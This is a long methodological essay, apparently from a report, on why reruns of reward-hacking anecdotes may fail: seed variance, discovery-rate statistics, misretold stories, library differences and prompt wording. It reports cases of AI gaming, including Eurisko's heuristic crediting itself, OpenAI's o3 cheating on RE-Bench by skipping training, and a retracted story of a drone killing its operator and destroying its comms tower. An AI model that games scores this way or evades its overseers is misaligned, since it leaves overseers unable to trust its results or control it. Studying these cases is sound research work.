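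Such a claim can still be useful if it is specific enough to test, as Sims's settling period is. Someone could build a simulator without it, see whether falling creatures evolve, and then add it to see whether they disappear. If both happened, that would show that the explanation makes sense, though not that Sims's own creatures behaved this way. Ecoffet and colleagues also report their bug and their patch in the same paper, but they published their code, so nobody has to rely on their word alone.

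The lack of a patch record is weak evidence that a loophole was never closed if the program is old research code without a public change log, and stronger evidence if it is an open-source environment with a complete history. If the version from the day of the experiment is still available and a reliable trigger fails in it, a later fix can't explain the failure. Anyone who defends a story by suggesting that the developers must have fixed the bug should run that test first.

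## Could the original result have been a lucky run?

A new search can miss an exploit even when the loophole still exists. One explanation is that the original search was lucky, in which case most reruns will probably fail.

### Why two runs of one algorithm differ

A neural network usually starts with random weights, so each run begins with a different network that plays badly. The optimizer then tries random actions or random changes, and it can only build on what it happens to try. The starting state may vary too, as it did in Q\*bert. Small early differences can grow because each step of the search starts from the result of the last. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that training runs with the same settings but different initial weights often ended with very different scores.

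*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known demonstration of how much results can differ by seed alone. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard test gave p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups, which researchers would usually take as strong evidence that the groups used different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two fives, and the most lopsided split will tend to show a large difference, so the p-value itself may not mean much. Still, few people at the time did enough runs to notice the problem. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own.

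Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *CRAX*, where they ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average result was about plus or minus 90 per cent of that average. It shrank to plus or minus 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

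*What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that, for language models trained with reinforcement learning, it takes 16 seeds per version to establish a gain of 5 percentage points and about 100 to establish a gain of 2 points. The usual formula is n ≈ 16(σ/δ)², where n is the number of seeds per version, δ is the gain, and σ is the spread between repeats of one configuration. These figures therefore imply that σ is about 5 points.

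These studies all measured average scores. The outcome that matters in a rerun of a reward-hacking story is whether the run found the exploit, which has a yes-or-no answer.

### One success in three

The Q\*bert glitch turned up in one of the three main training runs. If the true discovery rate were one in three, the chance of not finding it in three new runs would be (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. It would take eight runs to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once or more.

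One success in three runs is too little data to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. At the lower end, three runs would produce any success only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper end they would produce one success or none only 2.5 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, a rerun would need about 355 runs if the true rate were at the lower end and two if it were at the upper end.

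Three may not be the right number of runs to count. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' strategy averaged the 50 best copies at each step, but they also tried averaging five other numbers of copies, between 10 and 400, with three runs each. In total, they did 18 runs of nearly the same algorithm on Q\*bert.

A result that looks like luck may have a cause nobody has looked for. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, using another language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". On hard problems, the model learned to exploit one judge in only one of three seeds, but it learned to exploit a second judge, fine-tuned from the first, in all three.

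Chance could explain the one in three, but the seeds also differed in how often the model gave each worthless answer at the start, because the researchers had planted those answers at different rates in its earlier training. They calculated each answer's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, by multiplying its starting frequency by the judge's acceptance rate and by the 256 responses in a step. For the first judge, exposure was above 1.92 only in the seed where the model exploited it. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 became common in any of the 36 main runs.

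Differences like these would arise by chance in an ordinary experiment, but they would still be measurable. Comparing the starting behaviour of successful and failed runs therefore makes sense before attributing the result to luck.

### Searches and rollouts

The discovery rate is easy to confuse with how reliably a trained network performs an exploit from one rollout to the next. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who choose training seeds carefully may still neglect how much a single trained agent's results vary.

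In Q\*bert, variation between a network's games was almost unrelated to variation between training runs. Nine of the twelve networks in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' results got exactly the same score in all 30 of their evaluation games. Yet three of those nine came from one-hour runs of OpenAI's strategy that were supposed to be alike, and the best of them scored more than six times as much as the worst. Since one game was enough to measure each of these networks, playing more would not have shown what another run would produce.

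The network that had learned the glitch was much less consistent, succeeding in only 8 of 30 games. If someone loaded that network and played ten games, the chance of failing all ten would be (22/30)¹⁰, or 4.5 per cent, so ten failures would be a good reason to suspect that something else had changed. They would be much harder to interpret if they came from a newly trained network, which may never have learned the glitch.

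Someone who trains one new network and watches one game could miss the glitch at either stage. If both published fractions are about right, the chance of seeing it is 1/3 × 8/30, or about 9 per cent.

Separating the two kinds of variation requires testing several networks repeatedly. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports such tests for robot-arm controllers. With one type of controller, networks trained from four different seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten trials, and they differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. With another type, the differences between seeds were no larger than expected by chance.

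### How many failures are enough?

Failed runs cannot show that the discovery rate is zero, but they can put an upper limit on it. If the rate is p, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate still plausible, which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible discovery rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
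| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |

How low the ceiling needs to be depends on what the original experiment could have detected. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, proposed a test based on this in *Small Telescopes* (2015). A 2020 post on a statistics blog, *Uri Simonsohn's Small Telescopes*, quotes his reasoning that it is very hard to prove that something doesn't exist, but easier to show that the original study was an inadequate tool for studying it. His benchmark is the effect size that the original study had only a 33 per cent chance of detecting. A replication counts against the original evidence if it shows that the true effect is smaller than this.

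If each run had a 12.5 per cent chance of showing an exploit, the three original runs had a 33 per cent chance of showing at least one, because 1 − 0.875³ ≈ 0.33. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 12.5 per cent would take 23 runs in a row without an exploit, because 23 is the smallest n for which 0.875ⁿ is below 0.05.

For Q\*bert, that would take about 92,000 processor-hours. If we count all 18 runs as the original experiment, the benchmark falls to 2.2 per cent and the number of failures needed rises to about 135.

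Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, recommends far fewer reruns, only 2.5 times the original sample. Here that would mean eight runs, but if the exploit's true rate were 12.5 per cent, all eight would miss it 34 per cent of the time. His rule is for studies that have to reach statistical significance before they count as a discovery. A team can report an exploit after seeing it once, so even three runs can pick up fairly rare exploits, and ruling those out takes more reruns, about 7.5 times the original number.

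If all 23 runs fail, the original team probably had less than a one-in-three chance of seeing the exploit and happened to see it. The failures would not be a reason to doubt a well-documented exploit, and what a low rate means for optimizers in general is a separate question.

When the original seed and code survive, rerunning them tests for luck with much less compute. If the original run was lucky, most new seeds should fail, but the old seed should find the exploit again. If the old seed also fails, luck is probably not the explanation, unless the program has randomness that the seed doesn't control, such as the order in which parallel workers finish. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies sources of randomness separately for this kind of reason.

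### Why the first reported rate is usually too high

People write up experiments with surprising results, so the first rate reported for an exploit tends to be too high. Simonsohn describes the same problem in psychology, where journals have favoured statistically significant results. If the true difference between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations and each study has 20 people per group, the average published difference will be 0.78, almost four times the true difference.

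This bias is severe when each team does only a few runs. Suppose many teams each do three runs, and only those that see the exploit at least once report it. The lowest rate any of them can report is one in three, and the average reported rate will be p/(1 − (1 − p)³), where p is the true rate.

| True discovery rate | Share of teams that see the exploit | Average rate they report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 34% |
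| 5% | 14% | 35% |
| 12.5% | 33% | 38% |
| 50% | 88% | 57% |

We should expect a reported rate of about one in three whether the true rate is 1 per cent or 12.5 per cent.

This bias can arise even when researchers publish their failures. Chrabaszcz and colleagues published the two main Q\*bert runs that never learned the glitch. But they trained their simple strategy 144 times across eight games and six settings, and the press wrote about the game in which something strange happened. Lehman and colleagues' collection of surprises has the same bias. Some papers make it worse by reporting only their best few runs, which Henderson and colleagues complain was not uncommon.

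The simplest remedy is to estimate the exploit rate from new runs alone. If the exploit appears in one of 20 new runs, 5 per cent is a better estimate than any that includes the run that made the story famous. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, recommends that any report of reward hacking state the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit.

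### Searches that stop too early

A run can also miss an exploit because it ends too soon. In the warehouse example, a search that tests 100 programs in each of 300 generations makes 30,000 trials. If each trial had about a 1 in 185,000 chance of finding the shuttling trick, 15 per cent of runs would find it. With the same chance per trial, only 1.6 per cent of runs would find it within 30 generations, and 80 per cent would find it within 3,000.

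In a real search, the chance of finding the exploit changes as the search goes on. The Q\*bert agent's chances were probably tiny until it could almost finish a level. A search may also settle into ordinary behaviour and stop trying anything new, in which case more time won't help. So a discovery rate applies only to a particular search budget.

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the model collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a worthless answer before that exploit took off. Without planted answers, the model gave worthless answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that initial rate, a 300-step run would have produced about eight rewards in total, even if a judge had accepted every worthless answer. The three runs without planted answers showed no exploitation, which is good evidence that 300 steps weren't enough but almost no evidence about what would happen in 30,000.

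When an exploit does take over, the timing varies too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 runs training language models on programming problems in environments with known loopholes. They recorded the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were reward hacking. For eight training recipes they did ten runs each and used five to predict the median onset in the other five. The predictions were off by an average of 23.5 per cent. A rerun that stops near the typical onset will therefore miss the takeover in many runs, even if hacking would eventually take over in all of them. Deng and colleagues also found that hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, so matching the number of training steps isn't enough if each step contains fewer attempts.

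*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) shows how a small budget can make a rerun look reassuring. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent can block a monitoring camera and score twice. In the original experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a reward-hacking rate of 91.5 per cent, while MONA, a training method designed to prevent reward hacking, ended with none.

Heath tried variants of MONA in which a learned model judged the agent's actions. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. His best run with a learned judge showed no hacking, but that agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, while the original MONA agent did it 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath blames too little training, which seems right because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn how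 to cheat at it.

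## Could the story have been told wrongly?

Someone can use the right version of an environment, run plenty of seeds and still not see the exploit because the story is wrong about what happened. Suppose a listener repeats the warehouse engineer's story at another company.

She might get a detail wrong and say that the cart worked in a real warehouse. Anyone who then tests a physical cart and scanner is testing a system that nobody said had failed. She might also get the mechanism wrong and say that the cart confused the scanner by moving very fast, when the scanner actually counted parcels in both directions. A rerun based on her version might use a faster cart and a scanner that counts only one way, which would make the exploit impossible.

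The storyteller might say that the cart always learned to shuttle back and forth, when it did so in only three runs out of twenty. A single run without shuttling would then look like a refutation. Or the event might never have happened. Perhaps an engineer only asked in a meeting whether the cart could cheat by shuttling, and the storyteller remembered that it did. In that case, there is no original result to reproduce.

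### What OpenAI reported about CoastRunners

One of the best-known reward-hacking stories comes from OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016). In the game CoastRunners, the player races a boat, and most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark.

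OpenAI trained the agent with reinforcement learning. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 per cent higher, on average, than human players.

The post doesn't report how many agents OpenAI trained, how many found the lagoon, how long the training took or which seeds it used. It includes no code or actual scores. It also doesn't specify who the human players were, or whether "on average" refers to several games by one agent or to several agents. So it is good evidence that the loophole existed and that an optimizer found it at least once, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

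Clark and Amodei also write that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. This is a stronger claim than saying it beat some human players, and they don't explain how they established it.

The missing time limit could matter a lot in a rerun. A boat that circles keeps earning points, while a boat that finishes the race presumably stops. If the agent scored at a steady rate and the human players finished early, ending the agent's games a sixth sooner would reduce its score from 1.2 times theirs to the same as theirs. A reconstruction with shorter games could therefore accidentally remove the incentive to circle.

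### An Atari game that wasn't

Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a 2025 supplement to a textbook on AI and value alignment, retells the story and cites OpenAI's post. It describes the lagoon, the fire and the 20 per cent accurately, but it calls CoastRunners "an Atari boat racing game". OpenAI's post links to the game and labels a screenshot as a web game.

The mistake is understandable. OpenAI ran the experiment on Universe, its platform for training agents on ordinary software, and Universe offered both Atari games and games for Flash, a browser plug-in. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), lists the two kinds separately and mentions successful reinforcement learning on several Flash racing games. CoastRunners was probably one of those racing games.

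A student who relied on the case study would probably look for CoastRunners in the Arcade Learning Environment. The student wouldn't find it there and might choose another boat game, with different targets and perhaps no lagoon. If an agent trained on that game didn't circle endlessly, the student would learn nothing about OpenAI's result.

The platforms also work differently. Software can read an Atari game's score from its memory. Flash games store their scores in too many different ways for this, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the number off the screen. Universe also ran games in real time, with delays between events on the screen and the agent's response, whereas the usual Atari set-up waits for each action. An exploit that depends on reaching targets just as they reappear could be easier or harder to learn under those conditions.

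### Can anyone still run CoastRunners?

The original set-up would be difficult to restore. OpenAI has deprecated the platform, *Universe*, in favour of a newer library, Retro, according to a notice in the code repository. The instructions call for Python 2.7 or 3.5, which no longer receive updates, and a downloadable package containing the Flash games and Chrome with Flash. The repository has only the code for the agent's side, so anyone without the package can't rebuild it from there. OpenAI said that it would release the source for the other side later. It is unclear whether the public package ever included CoastRunners with a working score reader, because only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had one at launch.

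OpenAI's *Gym Retro* isn't a substitute because it runs classic video games through emulators, not Flash games in a browser. Its owner also archived the repository in May 2026.

The game may be easier to find. Room Escape Artist's *Flash Player is Dead! (Or is it?)* (2021) explains that the end of Flash Player made browser games unplayable, but that projects such as Flashpoint have preserved tens of thousands of them. A games website lists a boat-racing game with the same name, JoriGames' *Coast Runners*. The description mentions jumps and tight turns but no targets, so this could be a different game or a later version.

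Anyone who finds the right version of the game could test the loophole by playing it, without Universe or any training. They would steer to the lagoon, count the points per lap and compare them with the points from a normal race. This could show that circling scores more, but not how often a search finds the loophole.

### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

A retelling can describe the behaviour correctly and still get the cause wrong. Paul Scharre, who writes about military uses of AI, gave a possible example in an interview for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023), describing a reinforcement learning bot that paused Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, attributes a Tetris-pausing program to a 2013 paper by Tom Murphy. Murphy's program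 could try out button presses and go back before committing to them, and it selected for game states in which chosen values in the console's memory were higher, so it wasn't a standard reinforcement learning agent.

If Scharre meant Murphy's program, a rerun based on his description could easily fail. A reinforcement learning agent that gets points for clearing lines and no penalty for losing has no reason to learn to pause forever when it is about to lose, because it earns nothing more either way. But Murphy's program could look ahead and reject the button presses that led to a loss.

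A similar doubt applies to the creatures that Karl Sims evolved. Lehman and colleagues attribute the swimmers' impossible speeds to the simulator's crude time steps. Gwern quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that early walking machines exploited an obscure round-off error in the computer's arithmetic. These may be two separate exploits, since one account concerns swimming and the other walking. If both accounts describe the same exploit, at least one gives the wrong cause.

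A reconstruction could distinguish the two causes, because shorter time steps should weaken an exploit that depends on time-step error, while storing numbers with more digits should weaken one that depends on round-off. Someone who relied on Hillis's account might reproduce the old computer's arithmetic and still miss the exploit because they had chosen a better method for calculating movement.

Retellings sometimes leave out that the researchers caused the failure on purpose. In one popular story, a neural network that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs had learned to look for snow. Gwern traces a 2017 version to a paper by Ribeiro and colleagues on LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. They had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people using LIME would notice the problem. Finding that a network trained on ordinary photos of wolves and dogs didn't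 rely on snow wouldn't contradict the paper.

Retellings can just as easily misstate how often a behavior occurred. One news site claimed that the Q\*bert agent used its glitch every time. Even an accurate account can encourage this mistake. Lehman and colleagues call their anecdote about Sims "Why Walk When You Can Somersault?", but they write that the creatures fell over and only some of them somersaulted. A reader who remembers the title could wrongly conclude that a rerun full of falling towers had failed.

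### The tanks and the weather

The best-known story that probably never happened is about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot tanks in photographs. The network did very well, but then someone noticed that the photos with tanks were taken in different weather from the photos without them, and that the network had learned to recognize sunshine. Strictly, the story is about biased data and not about an optimizer exploiting its score, but people tell it for much the same purpose as stories about reward hacking.

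Gwern collected versions of the story going back to 1992, and they differ in almost every detail. The tanks were in the sunny photos in the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published that year, but in the cloudy ones in Eliezer Yudkowsky's version from 2008. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. In another version, the problem was the angle of the shadows, and in a lecture from 2002, armed robot tanks fire wildly on hazy days. One person remembers hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

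The story also came to be told with more certainty. The Dreyfus brothers' article introduces it as a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he told the story in a book the same year.

The story may be based on a real event. In 2013 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, emailed Yudkowsky to say that it came from him. By his account, about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that could detect tanks. He stood up afterwards, said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't tell Yudkowsky that anyone had checked whether this was true.

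Gwern thinks the talk was probably about Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall's work in the early 1960s. Kanal recalled that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no rebuttal appeared. As the story spread, people could have started repeating Fredkin's suggestion as a finding.

Their group's earlier work also makes overall brightness an unlikely explanation. A 1962 report describes processing images with a Laplacian, an operation that responds to local changes in brightness. A basic version adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. If every pixel brightens by the same amount c, the result changes by 4c − 4c, which is zero. The operation doesn't remove shadows or differences in contrast, so it doesn't rule out every way of learning the weather.

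Gwern makes a convincing case against the popular story, but its link to Kanal and Randall is less certain. Fredkin remembered an obvious difference in brightness, while Gwern notes that Kanal and Randall's photos seem to have been taken in similar light. Fredkin may have heard a different talk or misremembered the pictures after half a century.

A rerun can't settle whether the story was told wrongly. If someone trained a network on sunny photos of tanks and cloudy photos of empty fields, and it learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks, that would only show that such a mistake is possible. If it didn't make that mistake, the reason might be modern training methods, which often vary the brightness of images at random.

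The mistake is certainly possible. Gwern also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to recognize them. Dietterich was describing his own project, so his account is much better evidence than the tank story.

### The drone that killed its operator

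In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone killed the operator. After the trainers penalized it for this, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

DefenseScoop quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, posted a summary of the talk on its website that referred to "one simulated test" (excerpted in Willison, 2023). News sites quickly picked up the story. Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, a fact-check named after one of the headlines, lists reports by Vice, Insider and Fox News.

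The Air Force denied the story on 2 June. In Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), a spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton said he had misspoken and that "we've never run that experiment". According to the Society's correction, which appears in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, the thought experiment came from outside the military. The correction doesn't name the thought experiment's author.

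Hamilton was the only known source for the story, and he withdrew the claim. Channel 4 found no evidence that the simulation had taken place and strong evidence that it hadn't. That assessment seems right, although the Air Force had an obvious motive to deny such a story and outsiders can't inspect all its simulations.

Designers could easily build a simulation that produces the behaviour. They would award points for destroyed missile sites, let the operator block some strikes and allow the drone to attack the operator. An optimizer might well learn to kill the operator because doing so raises its score. That result would support Hamilton's view that the outcome is plausible, but it would be the first such experiment, not a replication.

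A failed rerun would be equally uninformative about the story. The drone gains nothing by attacking the operator if the simulated operator can't die or if every strike needs explicit permission. Hamilton's account doesn't settle these details, and there is no experiment to check them against.

### Memories, videos and logs

The word-of-mouth stories that worry Lehman and colleagues are sometimes told as comic relief during talks, and a speaker who wants a laugh has little reason to mention the number of runs. Lehman and colleagues reasonably argue that experimenters are well placed to report how surprised they were, but surprise doesn't help anyone remember a discovery rate or a software version years later.

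Different records protect against different errors.

| Possible error | First-hand memory | Video | Dated log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | Weak protection after many years | Good for anything visible on screen | Good for whatever it records |
| Wrong mechanism | Good if the witness investigated the cause | Weak, since several causes can look alike | Partial, since settings and scores may not reveal the cause |
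| Rare event told as typical | Weak without a count | None | Good if it includes every run |
| Event that never took place | Good if the witness was there | Good, if its origin is clear | Good, if its origin is clear |

A story told in the first person isn't necessarily a first-hand memory, because the teller may not have been there. Hamilton, for example, said "we" about an experiment that his own service never ran.

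Lehman and colleagues also link to videos of Sims's falling creatures and Krcah's somersaulting ones, which make it unlikely that the behaviour was imaginary. But a video of one somersaulting creature can't show how often runs produced such creatures, or whether a search or a programmer created its body.

Of these records, only a log can establish a rate, and only if nobody deleted the uneventful runs. Even a complete log may need interpretation. A log of Feldt's aircraft-brake scores, for example, wouldn't have shown the overflow that caused them.

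### Tracing a story to its first record

Anyone planning to rerun an anecdote should first trace its citations back to the earliest record, which should come from someone who did the experiment or was there. Gwern found that the tank story's citations stop at fairly recent retellings, such as Dreyfus's, without reaching such a person.

Citations of the tank story have to be traced as well as counted, because several can repeat the same source. A 1994 chemistry paper attributes the story to a BBC television programme, and a book from 2000 has a version that Gwern thinks was copied or closely paraphrased from that paper. Neither adds anything to the programme's account.

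In *Detecting Tanks*, the blogger jefftk considered a suggestion that the story came from an Army data collection at Fort Carson in November 1993. It couldn't have, because the Dreyfus brothers had published the story in 1992.

After finding the earliest record, researchers should list its details about the environment and its version, the optimizer, the scoring rule, the number of runs, the number of successes and the evidence for the cause. They should leave out details that appear only in later versions of the story. If the record conflicts with the popular story, the rerun should follow the record. Where the record gives no value, as with the length of a CoastRunners game, they should try several.

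It also helps to check whether the original source later issued a correction. Anyone who traced the drone story on 1 June 2023 would have found a named officer's first-person account on the website of the society that hosted his talk. The correction appeared there the next day.

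## Could the rerun itself be unfaithful?

Even with an accurate record, the right environment and plenty of runs, a rerun can fail because the new program differs from the old one. This happens most easily in a reconstruction, because a published description rarely describes everything a program does.

The warehouse engineers, for example, might publish that they copied the best control programs "with small random changes". Someone who rebuilds the search has to decide what counts as small. If her changes adjust only the cart's speed and steering, while the original ones could also reorder its instructions, her carts may never learn the exploit of turning round with a parcel still on board, even though she followed the description exactly.

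### What the account of AM left out

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called AM for his doctoral thesis. It started with concepts from set theory and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find interesting new ones, such as prime numbers. The reward-hacking story comes from AM's successor, Eurisko, but the dispute over AM is relevant because it shows how little a long description of a program can settle.

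Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as a case study of research that is hard to build on. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They wanted to know, among other things, where the program stored certain rules, how a rule could depend on what the program had just tried, and what Lenat meant by writing that the code blended rules together.

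Lenat conceded that the thesis was sloppy in places. Its appendix left out the opening conditions of the rules to avoid repetition, and some headings didn't match the way the code stored them. The code also merged groups of related rules, so the 243 printed rules corresponded to about 150 in the program, some of them very large. He maintained that he had described the control mechanism accurately and that only the rules lacked detail. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a forum post, attributes later critics' misunderstandings to the thesis's informal pseudocode. Lenat and John Seely Brown answered those critics in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

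Lenat also argued that the thesis couldn't have been too sloppy, because Ritchie and Hanna had guessed the right answers to several of their own questions. This is a fair defence of the thesis as an explanation of the program, but weak evidence that someone could rebuild the program from it. A programmer who has to fill twenty gaps, with a 95 per cent chance of filling each one correctly, has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting all twenty right.

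The choice of programming language may have mattered more than any of these gaps. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that AM worked by modifying small pieces of Lisp code, and that Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that these changes often produced useful mathematical concepts. When he tried similar changes on heuristics, the results were almost always useless. Someone who faithfully rebuilt AM's printed rules in a different language might therefore get a much less inventive program.

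Few people investigated such questions at the time. Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that researchers usually abandoned AI projects after a few examples, and that Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems were unusual.

### Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic

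Eurisko could create new heuristics as well as new concepts. It rated its heuristics from 0 to 1,000, partly by how useful they had been. One of the first it created, H59, soon had a rating of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. When he monitored it, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

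The loophole was that heuristics could edit the records used to rate them. They could also edit the rest of Eurisko's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it. His account is first-hand and gives a specific mechanism, but it doesn't include the text of H59 or the number of runs that produced something like it.

Eurisko is better known for designing the fleet that won a national tournament of the space wargame Traveller in 1981. Lenat wrote that it had found loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

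Anyone with the 1981 rules can check that trick by hand. Repeating the search would be much harder because Lenat was part of it. He gave Eurisko a starting fleet and let it run for 1,300 hours of computer time. About every 12 hours, so roughly a hundred times in all, he removed heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarded ones he understood and liked. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, but added that neither could have won alone.

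Leaving Eurisko to run unattended would not be a fair test of the story, because the run would lack its inventor, Lenat, who gave himself most of the credit. The journalist George Johnson wrote that Eurisko had followed principles it discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor", which could make Lenat's role sound smaller than Lenat said it was.

For decades nobody could try either kind of run. Lenat said he had kept no copy of the programs. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched for file names that Lenat had printed in his AM thesis and found his old Stanford files in a public archive. White_Flame describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and reports that another user later ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" in Medley, a revived version of its original programming environment. A thread called *eurisko lives* announced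 the 2024 run to Traveller players.

It isn't clear whether anyone has seen the recovered program take credit for other heuristics' discoveries. White_Flame's account doesn't mention it. If someone looks for the behaviour and doesn't find it, the original story could still be true, for several reasons. Eurisko created H59 during a run, so the saved files may not contain it. The surviving version may date from after Lenat protected part of the code. A new run might never create a similar heuristic, especially without Lenat's daily selection.

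A direct test of the loophole would avoid most of these problems. Someone could write a heuristic that adds its own name to the list of discoverers, put it into the recovered program and see whether the heuristic's rating rises. If it did, Lenat's story would be much easier to believe, although the test wouldn't show that Eurisko had ever invented such a heuristic. If the program blocked the change, the next step would be to look for the protection that Lenat described.

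### The same algorithm in different libraries

Researchers today can often download an algorithm instead of rebuilding it from a thesis, but different implementations of the same algorithm can still behave differently. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five implementations of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on 56 games, using the settings from the original publication for all five. Three implementations achieved superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15 per cent. Even the best three differed significantly from each other on nine games.

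In a smaller pilot study, they trained five implementations of DQN on three Atari games and looked for differences in the code. DQN agents start by choosing most of their actions at random and gradually do so less often. In the Stable Baselines3 library, the random actions start to decrease immediately, while in Dopamine they start to decrease much later. When a game has just started and there aren't enough earlier frames for the network's input, Stable Baselines3 duplicates frames and Dopamine fills the gap with zeros.

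Hundal and colleagues measured scores, not reward hacking. But an agent often has to do something odd by accident before it can learn an exploit, so the timing of its random actions could easily affect what it finds. A researcher who reports using "DQN" with a list of standard settings may not mention this difference in timing, or even know about it.

Differences between libraries can also reverse a study's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated a published comparison with a different implementation of one algorithm, and two of the three outcomes they tested flipped. They also identified 23 papers whose authors had assumed that implementations were interchangeable. Anyone whose reconstruction fails should therefore try a second library before concluding that the original story is wrong.

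### One sentence in the prompt

With language models, the wording of the task can matter as much as the code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In late 2025, a participant in a one-week project organized by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tried to reproduce the cheating on one task.

The task was to make a training script run faster while producing almost exactly the same model. The score depended on the running time, and the new model's weights had to be within a set distance of a reference model's. o3 could cheat by copying the reference model or otherwise skipping the training. Another language model judged that o3 cheated in all ten runs with the standard instructions.

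The participant then added a sentence telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own, but this made no noticeable difference. In a separate test, he instead added "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", and o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. If the warning had no effect, a difference this large between two groups of ten would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

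If someone had rewritten METR's instructions, included a warning about disqualification and done a single run, they would have had a 70 per cent chance of seeing no cheating, at the rate in this small test. They might have thought the warning was a harmless clarification, as the other added sentence was. It would be hard to guess in advance which sentence would matter.

The participant relied on one language model to judge the runs and only spot-checked the logs. If the threat made o3 hide its cheating better, some of the seven runs judged honest may have involved cheating. However, he saw genuine attempts to speed up training in those runs, such as changes to how the script used memory. He also used a public adaptation of RE-Bench that may differ slightly from METR's version, but any differences evidently didn't remove the loophole, since o3 cheated in all ten standard runs.

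### Reproducing an Anthropic result with open models

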